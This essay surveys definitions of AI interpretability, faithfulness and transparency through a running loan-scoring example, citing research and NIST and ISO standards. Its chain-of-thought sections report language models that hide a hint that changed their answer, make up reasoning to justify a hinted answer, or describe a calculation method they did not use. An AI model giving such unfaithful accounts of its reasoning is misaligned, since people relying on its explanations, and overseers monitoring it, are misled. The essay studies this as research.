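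Dividing the calculation into steps further reduces the number of checks. Suppose five of the ten concepts determine whether an applicant is a reliable payer, the other five determine whether the applicant's income is stable, and the decision depends only on those two results. Then 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 checks are enough. Both the reader's intermediate results and the reader's decision have to match the model's.

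Only a guarantee requires an exponential amount of work. About 1,000 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate the share of matches to within roughly three percentage points, however many inputs there are. But a sample easily misses rare exceptions. If the reader is wrong about one case in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain no errors about 90% of the time.

A reader who can see System A's formula and applies it doesn't have to check any cases, because the reader's calculation is identical to the system's. This is a good argument for the view that interpretability belongs to the model. Even if interpretability is a relation between model and reader, the model's form determines whether a person can establish that relation without running the model repeatedly.

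### A good score with the wrong idea

Matching outputs is not the same as understanding. Suppose the lender publishes System A's formula with its internal codes, 3 × F07 + 2 × F12 − F31, and a reader mistakes the code for late payments for the code for open loans, and the other way round. The reader then calculates 3D + 2L − Y, and believes that open loans count most. We can compare this reader with some others:

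| How the reader predicts System A | Matches out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Always expects approval | 15 |
| Expects refusal with two or more late payments | 22 |
| Uses the formula with the two codes confused | 23 |
| Expects refusal with two late payments, or with one late payment and two open loans | 25 |
| Uses the correct formula | 27 |

The confused reader does better than the reader with the simple rule. For our applicant, the confused reader correctly predicts that either one fewer late payment or closing the open loan would lead to approval, while the reader with the simple rule thinks closing the loan would make no difference. The confused reader is wrong in only four of the 27 cases, for example that of an applicant with two late payments, no open loans and no time in the job. System A gives this person 6 points and refuses, but the confused reader calculates 4 and expects approval.

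Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this kind of problem in general terms. Hypotheses about a model form an "equivalence class" if the available evidence cannot distinguish them, and what a person can discover depends on how they can interact with the model. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, an applicant who can ask only about their own case cannot discover that they have confused the codes if the answers happen to agree.

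The 2025 paper already notes that a translation can give the right results even when the meanings of two words are swapped. The January 2026 follow-up, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, keeps the requirement that outputs match and adds three more: the model should use only the information its task requires, its concepts should mean what they mean to the user, and its structure should belong to a class the user can reason about. Being linear or having few terms then matters only if it suits the particular user.

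The paper illustrates the last condition with a model that outputs yes when exactly one of two facts is true. In the example, a student can think only in weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where each x is 1 if its fact is true and 0 if not. In any such sum, the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for "only the first" and "only the second". The student therefore can't put the first two scores below a threshold and the other two above it. A researcher who also knows nonlinear formulas can use x₁ + x₂ − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which gives 0 for neither or both and 1 for exactly one.

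Although the model is tiny, it is still not interpretable to the student by this definition. The example is rather artificial, because in practice a student could memorize the four cases. Memorizing is not an option for a model with dozens of inputs.

### Models limited to the reader's vocabulary

In June 2026 largely the same researchers published a more general theory. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start by choosing the reader and then derive what a model has to be like. Their main example is a "bounded formal user", someone with a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding when each word applies, and limited time to reason. They set three requirements for this reader:

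1. The model and the reader mean the same thing by each concept.
2. If the concepts stay the same, the output stays the same.
3. The model combines concepts only in ways the reader can manage.

System A fails the first requirement for an applicant who thinks that a payment three days late doesn't count. System B fails the second for a reader who doesn't know that it uses overdrafts. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate a failure of the third with a rule that has a thousand conditions, which can be well defined and still be more than any human can process.

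They turn the third requirement into a test of the model's form. A function f is linear, for instance, if its value at any point c is the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

In System A, each late payment adds 3 points, so the points rise linearly with the number of late payments. If the lender squared that number instead, one, two and three late payments would add a total of 1, 4 and 9 points, which is not a linear increase. A reader who can handle only linear formulas could use the first version but not the second.

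Barbiero and colleagues conclude that linear models and decision trees are not interpretable by default. Calling them interpretable assumes that their inputs already mean something to the reader, which is reasonable for late payments but not for the pixels of an image. This is a strong objection to judging interpretability by size alone, because a reader can't interpret even a three-term formula without knowing what its quantities mean.

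Even a familiar word can fail the first requirement. Barbiero and colleagues asked models that answer questions about pictures which of two images was redder, and the models could give inconsistent rankings. Moondream2 made the most errors, but comparing its internal representation of each image with those of examples ordered by redness gave a perfect ranking. The model apparently contained the information needed to rank the images but did not use "red" consistently in its answers.

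Limiting a model to its reader's vocabulary can make its predictions much worse. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories using 623 concepts. When a model could use only these concepts, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second channel for everything the concepts left out closed most of the gap, but the information in that channel is, by definition, outside the reader's vocabulary.

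They also examined Steerling-8B, the language model with a library of about 33,000 named concepts. Considering only the named concepts, they found that its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which is still too many for a person to inspect. When they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions became worse. These experiments measure whether models meet the requirements. It would take a study with users to show that meeting them helps anyone understand a model.

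A fixed vocabulary also leaves out the possibility that the reader learns. Joshi and colleagues warn that people may project human concepts onto "alien" structure in a model. They think describing such structure may sometimes require new words, and they cite research in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. Teaching could therefore make a model interpretable to a reader without any change to the model. The lender might train its loan officers, but it can hardly expect every applicant to undergo training.

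### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

Experiments can test whether smaller models are easier for people to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability as a "fundamentally human" property that researchers cannot set or measure directly. They can, however, change features of a model, such as its number of inputs, and measure how people's behaviour changes. The paper reports four preregistered experiments of this kind, with a total of 3,800 non-expert participants.

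Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The researchers made the two models predict the same prices for the apartments in the experiment, so differences between the groups could come only from how the model was presented.

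In the first experiment, each participant saw twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model made large errors on them.

Participants who saw the formula with two inputs were best at guessing the model's predictions. By this measure, a small model was easier to understand, but only when people could see its formula. This suggests that interpretability does not belong to the model alone.

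The small visible model did not do better on the other measures. Participants did not follow its predictions significantly more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who could see a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the large prediction errors for the unusual apartments. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, closely replicated these results.

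In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model. The researchers again found no difference in how closely participants followed the model, but this time seeing the formula did not make them significantly worse at correcting errors. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments from noticing how odd the apartments were. In the fourth experiment, some participants received a message pointing out the unusual apartments, and seeing the formula was a disadvantage only for those who did not receive it.

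The explanation is plausible, and a later analysis of the first two experiments supports it. Participants who saw the formula with eight inputs had the most information to take in. They were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were less accurate. Showing people a model can therefore make its predictions harder for them to guess, even if the model has only eight terms.

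These results support using the number of inputs as a rough guide to whether people can predict the output of a model they can see, but not to whether they will catch its mistakes, which is what a lender would want its loan officers to do. Both models were very small compared with System B, so we can't infer from the experiments how the effects change at that size.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

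Counting inputs treats all of them as equally difficult. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity in sets of if-then rules. The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions, and believed that these people had often failed because they were rushing to get paid.

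The rules described either aliens' food preferences or medicines for aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a machine-learning system might produce. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether a change in the facts would alter the answer. Three experiments varied the size of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. The researchers ran each experiment once with food and once with medicines.

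| Change to the rules | Average extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect on response time for both food and medicines, while lines and terms had significant effects for only one of the two. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think people dealt with harder rules by taking longer.

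The length of a rule set is therefore a fairly poor guide to how hard it is to use. Two ten-line sets can differ greatly in difficulty if one introduces five new ideas. Lage and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable than smaller ones.

They were also surprised that participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named each new concept and defined it on a separate line than when the rules spelled it out wherever it occurred. In the theory of Barbiero and colleagues, concepts make a model easier to check, but they slowed these participants down. The two are compatible if the effect of a concept depends on whether the reader already knows it. "Late payment" saves a loan officer time because it replaces a list of dates with a familiar idea, whereas the participants had to learn each new concept before they could use it. A developer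 who shortens a formula by inventing a "stability index" may likewise make it harder to read.

Participants were also less accurate, and usually slower, at judging whether a change in the facts would alter a recommendation than at predicting the recommendation itself. Applicants who want to know how to qualify next time are asking the harder kind of question, so a test of prediction alone would probably overestimate how well they understand the system.

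More recent research has not settled on one measure. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles with user studies and sorted their measures of explainability into six groups. They also cite a study in which people's reactions to explanations differed with their background in AI. A model that does well in one study may therefore do badly in another that uses a different measure or different participants. In the apartment experiments, results differed by measure even within a single group of people. The lender can reasonably expect System A's three familiar terms to help people predict its decisions, but would need to test separately, with its own loan officers, whether they also notice when System A is wrong.

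## Whether an explanation must match the model's own process

A test with loan officers can show whether an explanation helps them, but not whether it describes the model accurately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". They complain that many authors confuse the two and that most do not say which one they are testing.

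### A convincing letter and a true printout

The lender's tests showed that System B refused our applicant because of an overdraft, and that one fewer late payment would have made no difference. Suppose the lender prepares two accounts of the refusal. One is a letter: "You had two late payments in the past year. With one fewer, you would have got the loan." The other is a printout of the 5,000 questions the trees used on this application, with the answers, the 500 risk estimates and their average.

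The letter is plausible but unfaithful, while the printout is faithful but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Jacovi and Goldberg think an account like the letter may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an account of it, and believes the account shows how the model reached the prediction.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words a text classifier supposedly relied on. The system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the classifier more when the highlighting looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, although the highlighting never showed what the classifier had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's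 opinions of an explanation nor their success in using it should count as evidence that it is faithful.

They want the same tests applied to models that developers call inherently interpretable, the kind Rudin recommends. System A passes easily because its formula is the whole model. But researchers also called attention mechanisms inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on whether attention shows what a model relied on.

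### What has to match

The phrase "reasoning process" is vague, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests of faithfulness depended on three assumptions, whose truth they leave open:

1. Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and vice versa.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and vice versa.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

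If we assume that each fact contributes independently to the decision, we can test an explanation by erasure, which means removing the facts it lists as most important and seeing whether the decision changes. The letter fails this test, but a true explanation can fail it too if some other fact is enough for a refusal by itself.

The assumption about two models is doubtful too. The lender could run System A from its formula or from the printed grid of 78 cells. Both give the same decisions within the grid's range, but a clerk using the formula adds up points, while a clerk using the grid looks up a number. A method that correctly reported this difference would count as unfaithful under the assumption.

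Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem by defining two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. A neural network calculates in a series of layers, so the values the explanation predicts at each layer should be close to the network's actual values. The analyst's formula has fairly high behavioural faithfulness to System B but almost no explanatory faithfulness, because its steps are nothing like System B's.

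### Completeness, accuracy and relevance

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An interpretable explanation describes a system's internals simply enough for its user to understand, in words that mean something to that user. A complete one describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. It is hard to achieve both, because a list of every parameter and operation is always perfectly complete but almost nobody can read it, while the descriptions that are easiest to read often give people little help in predicting what the system will do.

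System B also shows that the more accurate explanation can be the less useful one for anticipating behaviour. The printout is exactly right about one application but almost no help with the next. The formula is wrong about how System B works, yet anyone who has it can anticipate 95 of 100 decisions. The printout is therefore more complete under the half of the definition that concerns accuracy, and the formula is more complete under the half that concerns anticipating behaviour.

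Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify a description to increase trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification. They recommend that systems offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and that researchers judge a method by all of these descriptions. The lender could follow this advice by sending a short account and supplying the trees to anyone who asks.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, use three criteria to evaluate interpretations. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem".

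Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract knowledge about the world from data, so they need two kinds of accuracy. Errors can arise between the world and the model, and again between the model and the interpretation. The letter might be right about borrowers, who may well default more often after late payments, and still be wrong about System B. An economist studying defaults could perhaps accept that error, but an auditor checking whether System B treats people fairly could not. Murdoch and colleagues say that descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation matches the model, can matter more in such audits. The printout has perfect descriptive accuracy but is irrelevant to the applicant. Both accounts are therefore faulty by these criteria, whereas the printout would pass a test of faithfulness alone.

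### Whether a false account is still an explanation

On a strict view, an unfaithful account explains nothing. Rudin argues that a simple imitation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, so she proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation needs an independent check that could refute it. It cites the finding that some methods produce the same output even after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, which means those methods cannot be explaining anything about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines explainability as the feasibility of obtaining faithful explanations, so a system that could produce only the letter would not be explainable.

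Ordinary usage does not settle whether an explanation must match the model's own process. People who hear a false reason have not learned why something happened, but nobody finds the phrase "a false explanation" contradictory. The definition has practical consequences. If a lender has promised its applicants an explanation and the word covers false ones, the lender can keep its promise by sending a letter that gives a false reason.

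But taken literally, the strict view would exclude nearly every explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model or task, or for one region of inputs. For example, the analyst's formula may approximate System B well enough for applicants who have never been overdrawn.

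*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares simplified accounts of this kind to scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering, and engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. It breaks down at very large and very small scales, and satellite navigation has to allow for general relativity to be accurate enough.

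Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse to describe what a user of such a model has to know. A positive analogy is a property the model is known to share with the thing it represents, a negative analogy is a known mismatch, and a neutral analogy is a property nobody has checked. The missing overdrafts are a negative analogy between the formula and System B. The formula's treatment of years in the job is a neutral analogy until somebody tests whether System B treats them the same way. If the user doesn't understand these limits, the approximation is "at best" not comprehensible and "at worst misleading".

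Under this more lenient view, an explanation must still state where it stops being reliable, and the letter to the applicant does not. Mittelstadt and colleagues also doubt that most people need approximations. They compare them to a do-it-yourself kit that a trained professional can use to answer "what if" questions, and they recommend giving people affected by a decision contrastive answers they can discuss and contest.

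A third account, "System B would have approved your application without the overdraft," is true but very incomplete, and neither view gives a reason to reject it. An author can therefore require explanations to contain nothing false without requiring them to be complete, a distinction that becomes important with language models.

### Mechanistic explanations

Research on large language models has produced a narrower kind of interpretability, which is by definition about internal processes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, reserves "explainability" for explanations to ordinary people and "interpretability" for explanations to theorists. It then divides interpretability into behavioural interpretability, which studies inputs and outputs, as the lender's analyst did, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the processes between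 them. Chalmers wants mechanistic research to discover a system's goals and its model of the world, as well as the concepts it uses. The same concepts are active whether a system represents that lenders often refuse a certain group or has those refusals as a goal, so the concepts alone don't distinguish the two.

Even when explanations are divided by audience, those for ordinary people must still be faithful to the model's own process. A refused applicant may need simpler words than a researcher does, but both need the same account of what caused the refusal.

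Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- A model-level explanation is about the network itself. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. The software that picks a token, adds instructions or calls other programs belongs to the surrounding system.
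- An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes one event causing another, but there is no aether.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a chain of causes without gaps. To say that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated is to cite a law. The mechanism is that heated atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them. Correlations fail this condition as well, and so do purposes, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".
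- A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict.

System B is not a neural network, but the same standards can be applied to the three accounts of its refusal. The printout would meet them because the trees exist, the chain from answers to estimates to average has no gaps, and anyone with the system can rerun it. The sentence about the overdraft is true but gives no mechanism. The letter is falsifiable because it predicts what one fewer late payment would have done, and the lender's test falsified it.

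Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that explanations outside the definition are worthless. They restrict the word "mechanistic", not the word "explanation".

### Human categories inside the mechanism

The condition that an explanation be ontic is the most disputable of the four, because somebody has to decide what the parts of a network are. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers supply these parts themselves. It examines Anthropic's research on how Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's researchers identified internal features related to Texas and to naming a capital, which together lead to "Austin". The features came from a surrogate model, which sometimes splits concepts in ways that people cannot interpret, so the researchers sorted them by hand into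 "supernodes" with names such as "say a capital". According to Pafla and colleagues, the method gives interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts.

They worry that researchers put their own categories into a system and then mistake them for discoveries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that no explanation is free of human theory. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is built on the assumption that a network represents concepts linearly and uses few of them at a time. But they argue that if an explanation successfully predicts what happens at each layer, including when researchers interfere with the network, it would be miraculous for it to be entirely wrong. Anthropic's researchers did interfere with the features they had named, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that they merely projected "Texas" onto the network.

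Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) have a weaker argument that their categories are the only correct ones. Their paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, mentions two research teams that studied the same task and reached apparently valid explanations with inconsistent mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and no level is more mechanistic than the others. Researchers should choose the division that best supports the predictions and interventions they care about.

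This is a good reply to Pafla and colleagues, since a human category can still apply to a model. "Late payment" is a human category, and System A does add three points for each one. The reply doesn't help with the two inconsistent explanations, though, because they describe the same steps rather than different levels, so they can't both be true.

Pafla and colleagues prefer to define explainability by what people can do with a system. They imagine a clinic that uses a points system to decide which patients get priority. It adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein measured in the blood) and 0.5 for age over 65, and subtracts 1 for a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with at least 2 points get priority. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and any nurse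 can explain why the patient now has priority. A chatbot given the same facts also gives reasons, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

Under Pafla and colleagues' definition, only the clinic's score is explainable to the staff. This definition still depends on faithfulness. The nurse can rely on the extra point only because the clinic actually decides by that score.

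### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text reads like a report of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, using excerpts from each. It classified 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning, either in their method or in a safety argument.

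Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count such text as mechanistic explanation, because it comes from the system rather than the network alone. They also suggest that it is "epiphenomenal", a by-product that does not drive the result. That claim is too general, because the model takes in its own earlier steps as it generates more text, so they can affect the answer. A letter written after a refusal cannot affect the decision in this way.

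Written reasoning can be an explanation, a justification or neither, as three cases from Barez and colleagues show. In one, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is 13 and adds the three sides to get 30. If the model uses these steps to reach 30, the text explains the answer, at least in part.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do. Researchers who examined its internals found that it had partly relied on something like a memorized table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The description justifies the answer, because carrying the one does show that it is 95, but it is false as an explanation of how the model reached that answer.

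In the remaining case, the model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would lead to 4. Its text was neither an explanation nor a justification, since it did not report how the model got the answer and gave no good reason to believe it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls such steps "post-hoc reasoning", meaning that the model constructs them to rationalize an answer it already has.

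Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful. Changing a step should affect the answer, the answer should result from the steps, the text should include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound, such as logically correct. They admit that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but later call all four conditions necessary. Soundness seems to belong to justification instead, because if a model reaches its answer by a mistake, a faithful account must include that mistake.

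### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

Most experiments use a version of the trigonometry case. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, so they know the hint caused the switch. Then they count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

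Barez and colleagues report the results of two 2025 experiments, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Chua and Evans. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the test on three small models with three to eight billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models, which developers train to generate long reasoning before answering.

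| Experiment | Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | about 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Three small models | at most 20% |
| *Lie to Me* | Reasoning models | 69.7% or 82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice, with rates 20 percentage points apart, so the rate depends heavily on the design of the test. The two figures for *Lie to Me* describe the same texts. One comes from a language model that judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, and the other comes from a different automatic classifier. On hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the two differed by 43 points. The models in the 2025 experiments are also well behind current ones. The results show that models often leave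 out something that changed their answer, but a description such as "this model's reasoning is 39% faithful" is meaningful only if it also names the hints and the judge.

*Lie to Me* found that models often acknowledged the hint in their thinking, the text they produce before the answer, but left it out of the answer itself. One could call either text the model's explanation, but in these cases the answer is less faithful, and it may be the only text a user reads.

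### Whether leaving out the hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that these experiments wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model calculates in many parts of its network at once, so an explanation a few sentences long has to leave things out. It can omit the hint and still be accurate about what it includes.

They tested this on texts that had not mentioned the hint. In one test they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings and for 60% in the most favourable one, so those texts had contributed to the answer. This is good evidence against calling written reasoning a mere by-product, but even in the most favourable setting the model gave the same answer without its reasoning in 40% of cases.

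In another test, Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer the same question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in marks beside an option, raising k made little difference to this chance. They take a rising chance as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity.

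The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in only one answer out of eight, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentions it is

1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a person who receives one answer still usually gets an incomplete account.

Their remaining evidence is that a hint can change the reasoning a model writes, and so lead it to the hinted answer, without appearing in that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the related point that several properties called faithfulness are independent of one another. For example, the written reasoning may be enough to predict the answer without having caused it, or the answer may depend on the written reasoning even though it omits something important from the question.

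Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava about whether a model's written reasoning may leave out the factor that changed its answer. Their positions are otherwise closer than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues allow the text to omit some internal calculations, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Miller's work on contrastive questions suggests that whether the deciding factor can be left out depends on what the reader is asking.

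Suppose the lender has a language model review applications, and a branch manager has added a note to our applicant's file saying "I would turn this one down." The model refuses the loan and writes that two late payments in a year suggest a high risk. It would have approved the loan without the note. The late payments may truly have counted against the applicant, since the note may have led the model to give them more weight. But the note is why the model refused rather than approved, which is what an applicant who wants to appeal is asking about. With only the model's explanation, they would spend the appeal arguing about the late payments without learning about the note.

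## Transparency and explainability in standards and law

Lawmakers and standards bodies use the terms "transparency" and "explainability" differently from most researchers. For Lipton, a model is transparent to the extent that people can understand how it works. In official texts, transparency usually means that an organization discloses information about a system.

If the lender published all 500 of System B's trees, it would disclose almost everything about how the system calculates, making it much more transparent in the official sense. Its transparency in Lipton's sense would barely change, because nobody can follow all the trees together. System A, however, is transparent in Lipton's sense to the lender's own staff even if the lender tells the public nothing about it.

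In *A Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues compared definitions from the technical literature and found that none of the papers had considered how policymakers use these words. They define a transparent system as one whose behaviour a person knows and can simulate, which is close to Lipton's definition. But some researchers also use the disclosure sense. Tomsett and colleagues, for example, define transparency as how much information a system provides about its workings and training data.

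### NIST: what happened, how and why

The American standards institute NIST defines all three terms in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the purpose its designers gave it.

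The lender could answer each of NIST's three questions about System B's refusal:

- Transparency answers "what happened". System B processed the application, estimated a risk above the lender's limit, and the lender refused the loan.
- Explainability answers "how". Each of the 500 trees estimated the risk, and System B averaged the estimates.
- Interpretability answers "why", and what the decision means to the user. The lender considers the applicant too likely to default, and the overdraft made the difference.

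Of NIST's three terms, explainability is the closest to Lipton's transparency, since both concern the mechanism. NIST's definition of interpretability resembles that of Palacio and colleagues, for whom interpreting means assigning meaning. However, NIST also recommends improving interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which Miller would call giving an explanation.

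Transparency in this framework covers the model as well as design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system. "Meaningful" transparency provides information suited to a person's role and knowledge, so publishing the model's 500 trees on a website would not be meaningful transparency for most applicants. NIST does not treat publishing everything as ideal, and it wants organizations to consider the need to protect proprietary information.

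NIST had defined these terms earlier. Its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) grouped them under how people perceive AI systems. In that draft, transparency was about whether the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability was about whether people could easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability was about whether they could use the output to make a meaningful decision.

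The technology industry association ITI (2022) describes explainability as answering "why", a question NIST assigns to interpretability. Under NIST's definition, a company that promises customers "explainable" decisions might therefore have to describe the mechanism that produced a decision, while under ITI's it might have to give the reasons for the decision.

### The psychology behind NIST's distinction

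NIST's framework refers readers to a longer argument in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published as NIST IR 8367. The report draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which describes how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people who see a number or a text form a detailed "verbatim" mental representation of it and, at the same time, simpler "gists" that capture what it means to them. When making a decision, they prefer the least precise representation that still makes the distinction they need. For instance, someone planning a day at the beach may see a detailed chart of rainfall probabilities and remember only that there is essentially no chance of rain.

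Broniatowski argues that explanation and interpretation correspond to different representations. An explanation describes the process that produced an output, usually in technical detail. An interpretation conveys a gist and relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

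In a medical example, a model estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation lists the model's coefficients and the patient's symptoms, and shows how they produce that estimate. An interpretation for the doctor is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm others by promoting resistance. For System A, the explanation of our applicant's refusal would be how the score was calculated, and an interpretation might be "We consider your recent payment record too risky for this loan."

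The psychological research supports the view that people often decide based on a simple meaning rather than exact figures. It gives less support to defining "interpretability" and "explainability" this way, and Broniatowski cites only preliminary data for the distinction between the two processes. The examples also overlap. In an example about a rejected rental application, the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and is therefore a risk. Broniatowski then uses almost the same statement as an example of a causal explanation a person might offer.

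Broniatowski expects explanations to suit developers, who need to find faults in a system, and interpretations to suit users who know the subject but not machine learning. Chalmers reverses the terms, so "interpretable" could mean nearly opposite things in a contract between a lender and a software company.

A further risk for the applicant is that someone could write a convincing interpretation in this sense without examining the system, because it appeals to purposes and values. The lender's letter about default rates among similar borrowers relates the refusal to a credit system's purpose of avoiding losses, but does not mention the overdraft. NIST's definition of interpretability does not by itself rule out such an answer to "why".

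### ISO/IEC: explanations that may be justifications

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a basic vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines explainability as the property of a system "to express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way people can understand, as quoted in Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*. In the standard, transparency means that appropriate information about the system is available to relevant stakeholders, including anyone the system affects.

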